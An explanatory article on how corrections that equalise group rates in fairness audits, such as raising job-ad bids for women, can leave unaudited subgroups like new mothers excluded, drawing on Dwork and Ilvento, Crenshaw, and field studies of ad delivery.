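# Bias corrections that pass a fairness audit but harm an unprotected subgroup

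## Group fairness, composed systems and the groups an audit checks

Organisations that use software to choose people for jobs, loans or benefits sometimes find that it treats men and women, or racial groups, unequally, and adjust it until the rates match. The adjustment can satisfy an auditor while a smaller group inside one of the matched groups stays excluded or does worse than before. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives the example of a job advertiser who bids more for women's attention and reaches more women, but still fails to reach mothers.

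### Classifiers, audits and parity

A classifier is any procedure that assigns people to outcomes. It may involve chance, so the same person could get a different outcome on another run. Usually there are two outcomes, and the positive outcome is the one people want, such as getting an interview or a loan, or seeing a job advertisement. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or gender, that a law, a settlement or an audit requires someone to check. An audit compares outcomes across the groups that the protected attributes define. If the auditor finds a gap, the operator may try a mitigation, which is a change to the data, model, score threshold or bids intended to shrink the gap.

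New York City requires one such audit by law. Employers there may not use an automated tool to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set out the calculation in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The auditor calculates each category's selection rate, the share of applicants the tool moves forward, and divides it by the highest rate of any category to get an impact ratio. In DCWP's worked example, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women. Those rates are 48 percent and 47 percent, so the women's impact ratio is 0.979. The auditor then repeats the calculation for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for the fourteen combinations of those categories with sex. The calculation covers no other characteristics, such as parenthood.

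Selection rates alone leave open whether the applicants were equally qualified. Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, start from a woman at a consulting firm who says her employer discriminates against her. She compares herself with men in the same position, and in doing so she concedes that the firm may pay senior staff more than junior staff. So a claim of discrimination has to name two things: the protected attribute, and whatever the decision-maker may legitimately take into account. Dwork and Ilvento call the second the qualification. Conditional parity holds when

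Pr[Y = 1 | a, z] = Pr[Y = 1 | a′, z] for all values a and a′ and every z,

where Y = 1 is the positive outcome, a and a′ are values of the protected attribute (woman and man, say) and z is the qualification. In words, equally qualified people receive the positive outcome at the same average rate in every protected group. If 60 percent of women with a given engineering degree see an advertisement, then 60 percent of men with that degree must see it too.

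Several better-known measures are special cases of this formula. Without z, it becomes demographic parity, which requires equal rates regardless of qualifications. If z is the outcome the classifier tries to predict, such as whether a borrower will repay, then requiring equal rates among the people who would repay is equal opportunity.

The choice of z can change the result of the test. In 1973 the graduate division at Berkeley admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. Comparing applicants within each department, however, showed a small bias in favour of women, who had tended to apply to departments that admitted few people of either sex. The choice of z can also make the test useless. In a segregated city, postcode is a good proxy for race, meaning that it can be used to estimate a person's race when nobody has recorded it. An insurer who includes postcode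 in z therefore excuses in advance the racial difference that the test is meant to detect.

A system is nominally fair when it meets the chosen measure for every group that the audit checks. The measure is an average, so it can hide unequal treatment. Ritov and colleagues noticed that overall rates can be equal even when parts of the population are treated unequally, if the inequalities cancel out. They thought this was rare in practice.

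### How equal averages hide unequal cells

Suppose 400 equally qualified people apply for something, 100 in each combination of two races and two genders, and the classifier accepts them at these rates:

| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| White applicants | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Both races together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compares men with women, or Black with white applicants, finds a selection rate of 50 percent in each group, so both impact ratios are 1.00. Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, propose dividing the rate of the worst-off intersectional subgroup by that of the best-off. Here that gives 0.25, below the 0.8 minimum under the "four-fifths rule" in American employment guidelines.

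In the extreme version, a classifier accepts every Black man and every white woman and nobody else. This example comes from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), whose title gave the pattern its usual name. The researchers also found similar but less stark violations when they trained standard models on real datasets. This suggests that such cancelling is more than a curiosity, although it does not establish how common it is.

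Exact parity across all four cells guarantees parity on each attribute alone, but the reverse is not true. As *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) points out, if all four cells have the same rate, every average of them has that rate too.

Audits often leave out intersectional subgroups, mostly because those subgroups get small. With n two-valued attributes there are 2ⁿ combinations, and real attributes often have more than two values. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 subgroups from six attributes that a European auditor might plausibly need, even with age left out. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) rejects treating every combination as a new protected group because this creates too many groups with too few people in each.

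DCWP's own example shows how much one applicant can change the impact ratio of a small group. The tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for a ratio of 0.789, just below the four-fifths threshold. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been about 0.90. The rule lets an auditor omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, provided the published summary still gives the category's size and selection rate. Three of the fourteen combinations in the example are that small.

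### Crenshaw and the General Motors case

The idea that a person can face discrimination for belonging to two categories together, but not for belonging to either one alone, entered legal scholarship as intersectionality. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw (1989) argued that American courts used a "single-axis framework", in which a plaintiff claims either race or sex discrimination. One of her main examples was a suit by five Black women against General Motors.

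According to the Eighth Circuit's appeal ruling, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the company's St. Louis plant had employed only one Black woman before 1970, as a janitor. By late 1973 it employed 155. In January 1974, during a recession, General Motors cut the plant's workforce from 8,561 to 6,378 under a rule of last hired, first fired. It laid off people hired after May 24, 1968. Every Black woman in production had been hired after that date, so all of them lost their jobs.

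The women argued that the seniority rule carried the old exclusion forward. The district court told them they could sue over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both." It then dismissed the sex claim, partly because General Motors had hired women, all of them white, before the Civil Rights Act of 1964 took effect. In terms of the table, the judge checked the total for women but not the entry for Black women. The judge thought the race claim belonged with another suit already pending against the company. The judge also reasoned that recognising Black women as a class of their own would invite further classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". This is a fair description of the 2ⁿ problem, but the judge treated it as a reason not to examine the subgroup.

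Crenshaw concluded that on this reasoning the law protects Black women only as far as their experience coincides with that of white women or of Black men. On appeal, the Eighth Circuit declined to endorse all of the lower court's reasoning. It upheld part of the result on other grounds, after two new Supreme Court decisions, and reversed the rest. Crenshaw also acknowledges courts that ruled the other way, including the Fifth Circuit in 1980. The case is better evidence of how a single-axis comparison goes wrong than of what American law settled on.

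*Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, another of Crenshaw's cases, illustrates the problem with small subgroups. The court would not let a Black woman represent all the women at the company, so she could not use the overall figures on sex, and the figures for Black women alone covered too few people to prove discrimination. A plaintiff in that position loses whether the court refuses to treat Black women as a separate group or insists on doing so.

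Crenshaw explicitly argues that adding Black women to an existing framework will not solve the problem, because the framework was based on other people's experience. She was therefore not asking for a table with more subgroups. Fairness audits have adopted the statistical part of her argument but left out most of the rest.

### Subgroups the auditor cannot compute

In an audit that covers race and gender, Black women are an intersectional subgroup, meaning one defined by a combination of protected attributes. The auditor already has data on both attributes and can combine them to identify such subgroups, though they may be too small to support strong conclusions.

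Mothers are a different case. If the rows of the table were labelled "parents" and "people without children" and the numbers stayed the same, fathers would get the positive outcome 80 percent of the time and mothers 20 percent. But if nobody recorded who has children, the auditor would see only the overall rates, which are 50 percent for men and 50 percent for women. Even if the auditor also had data on race, crossing it with gender might not reveal the gap, since mothers may be spread across every racial group. Mothers are then an unlisted subgroup, a socially meaningful group defined partly by a characteristic that the audit does not check.

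A subgroup is unlisted or intersectional depending on which categories the audit checks. If a city audited for gender alone, Black women would be an unlisted subgroup. If DCWP added parental status to its categories, mothers would become an intersectional subgroup.

It may not be possible to add parental status to an audit. Dwork and Ilvento expect it to be missing from most employment data, and in some places the law forbids employers to collect it. In their formal model, Kearns and colleagues divide what is known about a person into protected attributes, which the auditor sees, and unprotected attributes, which the auditor may not even know exist, such as consumer data that a credit-scoring company has bought. Their algorithms for finding badly treated subgroups search only combinations of protected attributes.

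Demanding parity for every conceivable group does not solve the problem either. As Kearns and colleagues observe, any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it made mistakes about, and that set is a "group" only in hindsight. An audit therefore has to limit the list of groups it checks. Deciding to include new mothers but not left-handed applicants takes a judgement about society that cannot be derived from statistics.

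### Systems made of several decisions

An employer who doesn't know which applicants are mothers can still treat them worse by accident, by relying on anything in an application that correlates with motherhood. But most decisions are made in composed systems, where the outcome depends on several classifiers or decision-makers, and one of them may have information the others lack. Dwork and Ilvento study several forms of composition, and the simplest are easy to follow with invented numbers.

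Take a student who applies to several colleges. What matters most is getting into at least one. If each college would admit the student with probability p, and the k colleges decide independently, the chance of at least one offer is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p at 30 percent, a student who applies to five colleges has an 83 percent chance and an equally able student who applies to two has a 51 percent chance, though every college treated the pair identically. Equal numbers of applications do not cure everything. Two students with chances of 20 and 10 percent at each of the same five colleges end up at 67 and 41 percent, so a gap of ten points has grown to twenty-six. (With enough colleges it would close again, as both students approached certainty.)

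A person has to pass every stage of a pipeline, so equal pass rates at each stage don't guarantee equal outcomes. For example, a student may need both a place and enough financial aid to take it up. Suppose that in each of two groups, half the students win a place and half get the aid. If these are the same students in the first group but different students in the second, half of the first group can enrol and nobody in the second can. An audit of either office alone would find no difference between the groups. The New York rule covers tools that only screen applicants at an early stage, so a clean audit of such a tool is evidence about the screen but not about later stages.

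The third form is competitive composition, in which several tasks compete for one person and at most one wins. In online advertising, for example, advertisers decide whether to bid for the single slot on the page a person is viewing, and the highest bid wins. In a hypothetical case, a job advertiser bids on each of two equally qualified people with 80 percent probability. A seller of household goods, who always outbids the job advertiser when both take part, bids on the first person 10 percent of the time and on the second 60 percent. The first person sees the job advertisement with probability 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent, and the second with probability 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 percent.

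The job advertiser has treated the two people exactly alike, and nothing in its own data would explain the gap. The seller may have an ordinary commercial reason for the difference, such as knowing that the second person has just had a baby and is about to buy a lot. The seller may be allowed to use that information even where the law forbids the employer from asking for it.

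## Job advertisements that reach women but not mothers

The example of a job advertiser who reaches women but not mothers comes from a thought experiment by Dwork and Ilvento. Field studies have found the gap between men and women that the thought experiment starts with, but nobody seems to have measured what happens to mothers.

### The thought experiment

Sellers of home goods bid aggressively to advertise to women who have just become parents, because these customers are worth the most to them in the long run. An employer wants its job advertisement to reach people at the same skill level equally, with gender as the protected attribute. The home-goods sellers outbid the employer for new mothers, so the job advertisement reaches a smaller share of qualified women than of qualified men. This violates conditional parity, which the employer can detect from its own figures.

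The employer then raises its bids for women. It wins some auctions it used to lose, but only against advertisers who put a low value on the viewer. The home-goods sellers still outbid it for new mothers, so all the additional job advertisements go to other women. The employer stops raising its bids once the overall rates for men and women match. By then, new mothers are no more likely to see the advertisement than before, while other women are more likely to see it than equally qualified men.

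Fathers may lose nothing, because the home-goods sellers target mothers in particular. Dwork and Ilvento add that the harm can grow over time, since women's careers may stall if they keep missing job advertisements.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women are equally qualified for a job, and 200 of the women are new mothers. A home-goods seller always wins the auction to show an ad to a new mother. The employer reaches half of everyone else, or 500 men and 400 of the 800 other women. It therefore reaches 50 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.80, exactly the four-fifths threshold. To get full parity, the employer raises its bids for women until it reaches 500 of the 800 other women, or 62.5 percent of them.

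| Share who see the job advertisement | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 50% | 50% |
| New fathers | 50% | 50% |
| All women | 40% | 50% |
| New mothers | 0% | 0% |
| Other women | 50% | 62.5% |

The impact ratio is now 1.00. The correction has not stopped any new mother from seeing the advertisement, but each now competes with 100 more people who know about the job. The gap between new mothers' and other women's chances of seeing the advertisement has grown from 50 points to 62.5. The correction has also removed the employer's only clue to the problem, the ten-point gap between men and women, which might have led someone to ask which women were missing.

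The same calculation works for other numbers. Let r be the rate for men, s the share of women who are new mothers, and x the rate that the other women need. New mothers contribute nothing to the women's total, so the overall rate for women is

s × 0 + (1 − s) × x.

Setting this equal to r gives

x = r / (1 − s).

In the example, x = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. If new mothers were 30 percent of the women instead of 20 percent, the employer would have to reach about 71 percent of the other women.

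Since x is a share of people, it can't be more than 1. When r is greater than 1 − s, the employer can reach every other woman and still fall short of the men's rate. Suppose it starts by reaching 90 percent of everyone except new mothers, or 900 men and 720 women. Reaching all 800 of the other women raises the women's rate to 80 percent. The only way left to get parity is to reach 800 men instead of 900. A hundred men, possibly including some fathers, no longer see the advertisement, and still no new mother sees it. This last step is levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

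The gap doesn't depend on the home-goods seller winning every time. If the employer reaches a share m of new mothers, the formula becomes x = (r − sm) / (1 − s). With m at 10 percent, the employer must reach 60 percent of the other women, so new mothers are still 50 percentage points behind them.

A more important assumption is that new mothers cost much more to reach than other women. As the employer raises its bids, it first reaches the additional women who cost the least. It needs 100 more women, and there are 400 it hasn't yet reached who aren't new mothers. If most of those 400 cost less to reach than new mothers, the employer will achieve parity before it bids enough to reach any new mothers. If new mothers cost only slightly more than other women, the same correction would reach some of them too.

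The employer could also get parity by outbidding the home-goods seller for 100 of the new mothers and leaving the other women at 400. Every group in the table would then be at 50 percent. But this would cost more, and an audit of gender alone would give the same result either way. An employer with a limited budget would have little reason to do this, even if it knew which women were mothers.

### A careers advertisement in 191 countries

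The gap at the start of the example has been found in practice. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, worked with a small website that gives information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The website ran the same Facebook advertisement in 191 countries, aimed at both men and women aged 18 and over. It first offered at most $0.20 per click, then after a week raised the limit to no more than $0.60 in 29 countries where the advertisement had not yet reached 5,000 people. Facebook chose the winner of each auction using the bids and its prediction of how likely the person was to click.

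Facebook showed the advertisement about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women, so men got 28 percent more showings. Women got fewer in every age group, but the size of the gap varied. They got 13 percent fewer than men at ages 18 to 24, 25 percent fewer at 25 to 34, and 31 percent fewer at 35 to 44. (For ages 25 to 34, Lambrecht and Tucker (2021), in *Algorithm-Based Advertising*, give a shortfall of 40 percent. That figure may count people instead of showings, since women who saw the advertisement at all tended to see it more often than men did.)

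Women clicked more often than men, on 0.167 percent of showings against 0.131 percent, so Facebook's software could not have learned to favour men from a lower click rate among women. Women also made up 54 percent of Facebook's American users and liked and commented on more posts than men did, so they were not hard to find there.

Lambrecht and Tucker also considered whether the software had picked up local prejudice. They compared countries by women's employment, women's schooling and an index of equality, and found that none was clearly related to the gap between the numbers of men and women the advertisement reached. This check is weaker than the others because the equality index covered only 42 countries, and the researchers grouped every country with missing data with those that scored at or below the median.

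The remaining explanation was competition from other advertisers. Facebook suggests how much to bid for a given audience, and its suggestions averaged about 5 cents more for women than for men. Data from an unrelated retailer may explain the difference, because women who clicked on its advertisements were more likely than men who did to put something in their shopping basket. A shop can therefore make money by paying more to reach women, and an advertiser who bids the same amount for everyone will lose more of the auctions for women.

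The researchers then ran similar advertisements in the United States on three other platforms:

| Platform | Showings to women | Showings to men | Showings to women per 100 to men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (191 countries) | 1,983,915 | 2,531,798 | 78 |
| Google's display network | 26,817 | 38,000 | 71 |
| Instagram | 1,560 | 9,595 | 16 |
| Twitter | 52,363 | 66,243 | 79 |

Men got more showings everywhere, although the three later tests had budgets of only $100 to $200 each. Instagram had by far the largest gap, but men there were also more than twice as likely to click, so competition may not be the main reason. Lambrecht and Tucker couldn't observe the auctions, and they describe their evidence about other advertisers' bids as suggestive. In Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*, Facebook's vice-president of ads, Rob Goldman, said that demand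 from other advertisers was one reason a campaign might reach more men or more women.

Other researchers have found that the platform's own predictions also matter. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) presents evidence that Facebook automatically classified the image in an advertisement and used the result to estimate who would find the advertisement relevant, which could skew delivery before any viewers had reacted. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) compared advertisements for pairs of jobs with similar requirements but different proportions of male and female workers, such as delivery drivers for Domino's and for Instacart. The auditors found skewed delivery on Facebook. Other advertisers' demand for women can't easily explain this, because it should affect both advertisements in a pair about equally. One of the auditors, Korolova, told The Intercept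 (2021) that past clicking behaviour was a possible cause.

### What the field test leaves open about mothers

Who benefits from higher bids depends on why the women's rate is low. In the invented example, the rate is 40 percent because 200 new mothers never see the advertisement and half of the other women do. The rate would also be 40 percent, and a gender audit would give the same result, if every woman, mother or not, had a 40 percent chance of seeing it. Bidding more for women could then help mothers as much as other women.

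Lambrecht and Tucker's data don't distinguish mothers from other women, because Facebook gave them only totals by country, age group and gender. Suggested bids were higher for women than for men of the same age, by about 13 cents at ages 25 to 34 and 10 cents at 35 to 44, though the estimate for the younger group is imprecise. Many women have young children at those ages, which could explain the difference. But bids were also about 8 cents higher for women aged 55 and over, which new motherhood can hardly explain. Advertisers may value women because they do much of the household shopping.

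The field test therefore supports one part of the example, that demand from shops can plausibly keep a job advertisement from women without the employer wanting this. It is not evidence that mothers account for the women who were missed, or that higher bids for women would fail to reach mothers.

### Why the employer misses the cause

An advertiser may not be able to detect the problem from its own bills. In the Facebook test, the average price of a click was $0.12086 for men and $0.12087 for women. The website had set the same maximum bid for both and paid only for clicks on advertisements that Facebook showed, so the auctions it lost, including those for the women who cost the most to reach, did not affect the average. Facebook also displayed a single suggested bid for the whole audience, so the researchers had to collect the prices for each age and gender separately. Facebook has since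 made this harder by changing its reporting.

In the mothers example, even separate prices for men and women would not reveal the problem. The employer would learn that reaching women costs more on average, and might well decide to bid more for them. To see the problem, it would have to know which women were mothers.

Nobody in the example needs to intend any harm to mothers. The home-goods seller wants customers, the employer wants to reach more women, and the platform sells space to the highest bidder. Dwork and Ilvento consider it debatable whether home-goods sellers should bid more for women than for men, but they accept that some targeting is clearly justified, as with maternity clothes. Publishing the platform's code might not help much. Lambrecht and Tucker expect that readers would find only an algorithm for keeping advertisers' costs down, which looks harmless unless they also know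 what other advertisers are willing to pay.

### Attempts to correct the gap

In slides from an early version of their study, Lambrecht and Tucker (2017) proposed the correction that Dwork and Ilvento warn about. They wrote that an advertiser could easily solve the problem by running separate campaigns for men and women and paying more to reach women. They also listed the study's focus on gender alone as a limitation, and asked what an advertiser could do about characteristics that are harder to address, such as race or economic marginalisation.

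When the researchers tried to run separate campaigns for men and women, Facebook rejected the campaigns because it did not let advertisers exclude either gender from an employment advertisement, citing American employment law. Lambrecht and Tucker call it ironic that a rule against discrimination stopped them from correcting an imbalance. They suggest that platforms could offer to distribute an advertisement equally across specified demographic groups. Meta, Facebook's parent company, later built a similar system for housing advertisements. Such a system can balance only the specified groups, so it could still leave out mothers. Dwork and Ilvento have a different remedy, in which the platform randomly picks which advertiser can consider each person.

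Google has similar restrictions. Employers advertising jobs in the United States and Canada may not target people by gender, age, parental status or marital status, according to Google's *Restricted targeting in Personalized advertising*. Its *FAQs related to the update to the Personalized advertising policy* explain that employers may not change their bids for these groups either. An American employer therefore can't make the thought experiment's correction directly on Google. It could try to reach more women indirectly, for instance by choosing audiences with interests more common among women. The same difficulty could then arise, since the cheapest women to reach would still be those other advertisers bid little for.

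### Parents in online advertising today

The home-goods seller's side of the example is realistic. Google's *About demographic targeting* describes how an advertiser can target parents, or bid more for them while still showing the advertisement to everyone. Google also offers a category for parents of infants up to a year old. It takes some demographic information from account settings and estimates the rest from online activity. Meta's *Advanced targeting*, a guide for developers updated in June 2026, lists family status as a targeting option, with separate restrictions for job advertisements in the United States.

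Google doesn't let employers target parents, but with the right setting they can see reports by parental status for search and display campaigns. An employer that checked these reports might find that few parents saw its advertisement. It would still have to work out whether this affected mothers more than fathers, and how many qualified parents it could have reached. The reports would also leave out some parents, because Google puts people in an "Unknown" category when it can't identify their parental status.

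There appears to be no published audit of how job advertisements reach parents. The closest field evidence concerns a different group that a gender correction can miss. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with an American state agency that was using Google Search to advertise a website for current and prospective business owners. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally. Google labelled each user male, female or unknown, and earlier research suggests that people labelled unknown are more likely to be poor or non-binary.

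The agency had been running one campaign to get as many clicks as possible. Over 31 weeks, 55.0 percent of its showings to users with a known gender went to men. Corpus and Koenecke then replaced it with four smaller campaigns, splitting the budget equally between men and women, and alternated between two pairs. In each pair, an advertisement aimed at men ran alongside one aimed at women. The men's advertisement also targeted users of unknown gender in one pair, and the women's did in the other.

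The two single-gender campaigns together show roughly what happens when an advertiser targets only men and women. Men got 52.2 percent of the showings. The researchers suggest that men's share may have stayed above 50 percent because women cost more to reach, so the same money bought fewer showings to them, but they could not isolate the cause. Nobody in the unknown category saw these advertisements, yet the measure of balance improved because it counted only people labelled male or female.

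This is the same kind of failure as in the mothers example, but with a simpler cause. Google has no option to target people of unknown gender on their own, so an advertiser that targets men and women separately excludes them. No competitor outbid the agency for them. The researchers could also anticipate the problem, because Google reports how many users are in the unknown category.

The other two campaigns, which included people of unknown gender, left nobody out of the audience. They also cost less than targeting men and women alone, but they did little to correct the original imbalance. Men received 54.7 percent of the showings, and the margin of error easily included the original 55.0 percent. Corpus and Koenecke estimate that, at the original campaign's scale, such advertisements would have reached about 400 more women, compared with more than 4,000 for those aimed at a single gender.

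The agency's other campaign, which aimed for further clicks within the website, started close to balance, with men getting 48.6 percent of the showings. Targeting only men and women raised men's share to 52.6 percent, while including people of unknown gender brought it to 49.4 percent. The replacement campaigns ran for only six weeks, and the researchers could not determine why the two campaigns responded so differently.

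## What parity tests can and cannot detect when systems interact

In the mothers example, a gender audit shows a gap before the employer raises its bids and none afterwards, although new mothers don't see the advertisement in either case. In an appendix, Dwork and Ilvento work out when a parity test will detect that one system has interfered with another. Their main results concern two tasks that compete for the same person.

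### When competition breaks parity

Suppose the employer's classifier would accept a person with probability p, and the seller's classifier would accept the same person with probability p′. They decide independently, and when both accept, the employer wins with probability b. The person then sees the job advertisement with probability

p(1 − p′) + pp′b = p − pp′(1 − b).

The term after the minus sign is the employer's loss to competition. The employer loses a person it would have reached only when both advertisers want that person and the employer loses the tie. If the employer's classifier satisfies conditional parity on its own, the average of p is the same for equally qualified men and women. Parity then holds under competition only if the average loss is also the same for these men and women.

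In the mothers example, p is 0.5 for everyone. The seller always wants new mothers and always wins, so p′ is 1 and b is 0 for them. The employer therefore loses 50 percentage points on new mothers and nothing on anyone else. New mothers are a fifth of the women, so the average loss is 10 points for women and zero for men, and the gender audit detects this gap.

Theorem 25 extends this to almost any pair of tasks. It assumes that among people equally qualified for the job, at some level of interest in household goods (among keen buyers, say), the employer stands to lose more ties in one protected group than in another. That can happen because one group contains more keen buyers, or because the seller outbids the employer more often for that group's keen buyers. Under this assumption, there is always a pair of classifiers that each satisfy parity alone but violate it when combined.

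The proof constructs the pair, starting with two classifiers that treat equally qualified people identically and never accept anyone with certainty. If parity already fails when they compete, the proof is done. If parity holds, the proof makes the seller slightly more likely to accept keen buyers. The seller still treats all keen buyers alike, so its classifier remains fair on its own. But the employer's losses now rise by more in one group than in the other, so parity fails.

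(Dwork and Ilvento state the condition using the chance of winning a tie, while the formula depends on the chance of losing one. The difference matters for an employer who wins every tie. It loses nobody, however many keen buyers each group contains.)

The theorem proves that such classifiers exist but doesn't show how often they occur. Still, parity looks fragile, because in the proof a small change in a rival's behaviour is enough to break it.

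### Equal rates by race, and no older women

The losses balance automatically in one situation. Dwork and Ilvento call two tasks unrelated when a person's protected group and qualification for one task give no information about their qualification for the other. By Lemma 27, parity always holds when unrelated tasks compete if each classifier treats equally qualified people identically and the chance of winning a tie is the same for everyone.

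In the formula, p and 1 − b are constant among people equally qualified for the first task. Only p′ varies, and it depends on qualification for the second task. If the tasks are unrelated, every protected group contains the same mix of second-task qualifications, so the average p′, and therefore the average loss, is the same in each group.

Losses that are equal on average across groups can still fall entirely on one kind of person. In Dwork and Ilvento's illustration, a hospital wants older adults to see a notice about cancer screening. Because outreach has differed by race in the past, it checks its rates by race. A grocery chain is advertising home delivery, mainly to women, and also wants to avoid racial discrimination. Suppose a town has 100 people over 50 and 100 younger people in each combination of two races and two genders. The hospital bids for everyone over 50. The grocery chain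 bids for every woman and wins every tie.

| Share of people over 50 who see the notice | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 100% |
| Women | 0% | 0% |
| Men and women together | 50% | 50% |

Half of the older adults of each race see the notice, so the hospital passes its audit, but no older woman sees it. Each race has equal numbers of men and women at every age, so race and age don't help predict who is a likely grocery customer. The tasks therefore count as unrelated.

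The hospital could find the problem by adding gender to its audit. Gender predicts who is a likely grocery customer, so the tasks would no longer be unrelated, and the auditor would see 100 percent for men and zero for women. Whether two tasks are unrelated therefore depends partly on which attributes the auditor checks. The employer has no equally easy fix. If the home-goods seller pursued new fathers as eagerly as new mothers, the employer would lose equal shares of men and women, and the original gender gap would disappear. Parents would still miss the job advertisement, but the gender figures would not show it.

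### A learner that simulates unrelatedness

Dwork and Ilvento warn that a classifier may learn to exclude a subgroup by simulating unrelatedness. They have in mind an employer whose software keeps adjusting its bids until men and women see the advertisement at the same rate. The final figures look like those of an employer whose rivals ignore gender and parenthood.

If the software receives only the two rates as feedback, it cannot distinguish these situations. Because new mothers cost the most to reach, it can arrive at bids that exclude them even if nobody designed it to.

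An advertiser that wanted to exclude mothers could do so even without competitors. Dwork and Ilvento stress competition because competing advertisers are especially likely to target particular subgroups, and it is hard to predict which ones.

### When the test raises a false alarm

Parity can also fail when a second decision has made people's chances more alike. Suppose two groups apply to a college, and the audit places all the applicants in the same qualification band. Everyone in the first group has a 75 percent chance of admission. In the second group, the half at the top of the band are certain to get in, and the half at the bottom have a 50 percent chance. Both groups average 75 percent, so the college satisfies parity.

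If everyone also applies to a second college that uses the same probabilities and decides independently, the chance of at least one offer in the first group is 1 − 0.25², or 0.9375. In the second group, it is 1 for the stronger half and 1 − 0.5², or 0.75, for the weaker half, which averages 0.875. An auditor who compares the share of each group with at least one offer finds a gap of more than six percentage points.

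Yet every difference between individuals has shrunk, with the strongest and weakest applicants now 25 points apart instead of 50. The gap between the groups appears because a second application helps less as a person's chance approaches certainty. A group with widely spread chances therefore gains less on average than a group whose members are all in the middle.

The direction of the gap depends on the kind of decision. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, an employer considers three people in random order and hires the first one it accepts. One has a 75 percent chance of being accepted when considered, and the other two have chances of 100 and 50 percent. The person with the 75 percent chance gets the job 31 percent of the time, while the other two average 34 percent, so this time the mixed group does better.

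Treating everyone in the band identically would restore parity, but the colleges would have to ignore real differences between applicants. Dwork and Ilvento regard this as discarding useful information to satisfy a technicality. That judgement assumes the differences within the band are legitimate. If they came from a biased test score, the audit would have found a real problem, since people in the second group are twice as likely to get no offer (12.5 percent against 6.25 percent).

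### Drawing the task before considering the person

Dwork and Ilvento's simplest remedy for competition is RandomizeThenClassify. For each person, the platform draws one task at random, using the same odds for everyone, and runs only that task's classifier. If the classifier rejects the person, the slot stays empty. The platform can do this without the advertisers coordinating or revealing anything to one another.

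Theorem 26 guarantees that this restores parity if each classifier satisfies parity on its own. A person's chance of seeing the job advertisement is now the chance of drawing the job task multiplied by p. The first number is the same for everybody, so it scales every group's average equally. The seller's interest in new mothers no longer affects anyone's chance of seeing the job advertisement.

Suppose the platform tosses a fair coin for each of the 2,000 people in the mothers example. The employer's classifier accepts half of qualified people, so everyone, including new mothers, has a 25 percent chance of seeing the job advertisement.

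| | Employer alone | Ordinary auction | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who see the job advertisement | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| New mothers who see it | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Other women who see it | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 500 |

The procedure reduces volume. The employer reaches half as many people as it would without a competitor, and the seller reaches 100 new mothers instead of 200. The platform fills 600 of its 2,000 slots, compared with 1,100 in the ordinary auction, so it has little commercial reason to adopt the procedure. The employer could recover its volume by accepting every qualified person, which would give each of them a 50 percent chance of being reached, the most a fair coin allows.

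The theorem guarantees fairness only for groups that the original classifier treated fairly. New mothers benefit here because the employer's own classifier treats them like anyone else. If it accepted 62.5 percent of other women and no new mothers, the coin would halve those rates to 31.25 percent and zero, and a gender audit would still find parity. An employer that had already raised its bids for all women would also have to undo that correction. Otherwise women would have a 31.25 percent chance and men 25 percent, because the correction would compensate for a competitor that no longer reduced women's chances.

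### Thinning everyone to the least reachable person's chance

Sometimes the organisation that runs the second task has no control over the first. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a school where football trials come before orchestra auditions, and students who join the team cannot join the orchestra. If even the best player has at most a 50 percent chance of joining the team, the orchestra can still consider every student at least half the time.

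Lemma 22 uses the probability q that a given student is still available. Let q_min be the lowest q in the school. When a student turns up, the orchestra holds a normal audition with probability q_min / q and otherwise turns the student away. Every student's overall chance of an audition is then q × q_min / q = q_min. The star player always gets an audition when available, while a student the football team would never take gets one only half the time.

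The lemma requires that everyone have some chance of being available and that the orchestra alone control its places. In the mothers example, the home-goods seller takes every new mother, so q_min is zero and the employer would have to stop showing the advertisement altogether. Dwork and Ilvento similarly point out that no rule applied in one school district can guarantee equal treatment to students in a neighbouring district that cannot afford an orchestra.

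Thinning gives a poor result even when new mothers have a small chance of being reached. Suppose the seller leaves 10 percent of new mothers for the employer, whose classifier again accepts half of the people it considers. Before thinning, the employer reaches 500 men, 400 other women and 10 new mothers. Thinning levels down the other groups, leaving everyone with a 5 percent chance, so the employer reaches 50 men, 40 other women and the same 10 new mothers. The employer could then accept more of the people it considers, but nobody's chance could rise above 10 percent.

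### Why a fair system may need to use parental status

To apply Lemma 22, the employer has to know who is hard to reach, because it must consider every available new mother and only a tenth of everyone else. It can't do this without parental status or a good proxy. The more constructive correction, bidding extra for new mothers, requires the same information.

An auditor who examined the thinned classifier by itself would find that it accepts 50 percent of new mothers and 5 percent of equally qualified people who are not new mothers. This would look like an extreme preference based on a characteristic irrelevant to the job, but the classifier produces equal treatment in the market the employer designed it for. A classifier that ignores parental status would appear fair in the same audit, even though it leaves mothers out in that market.

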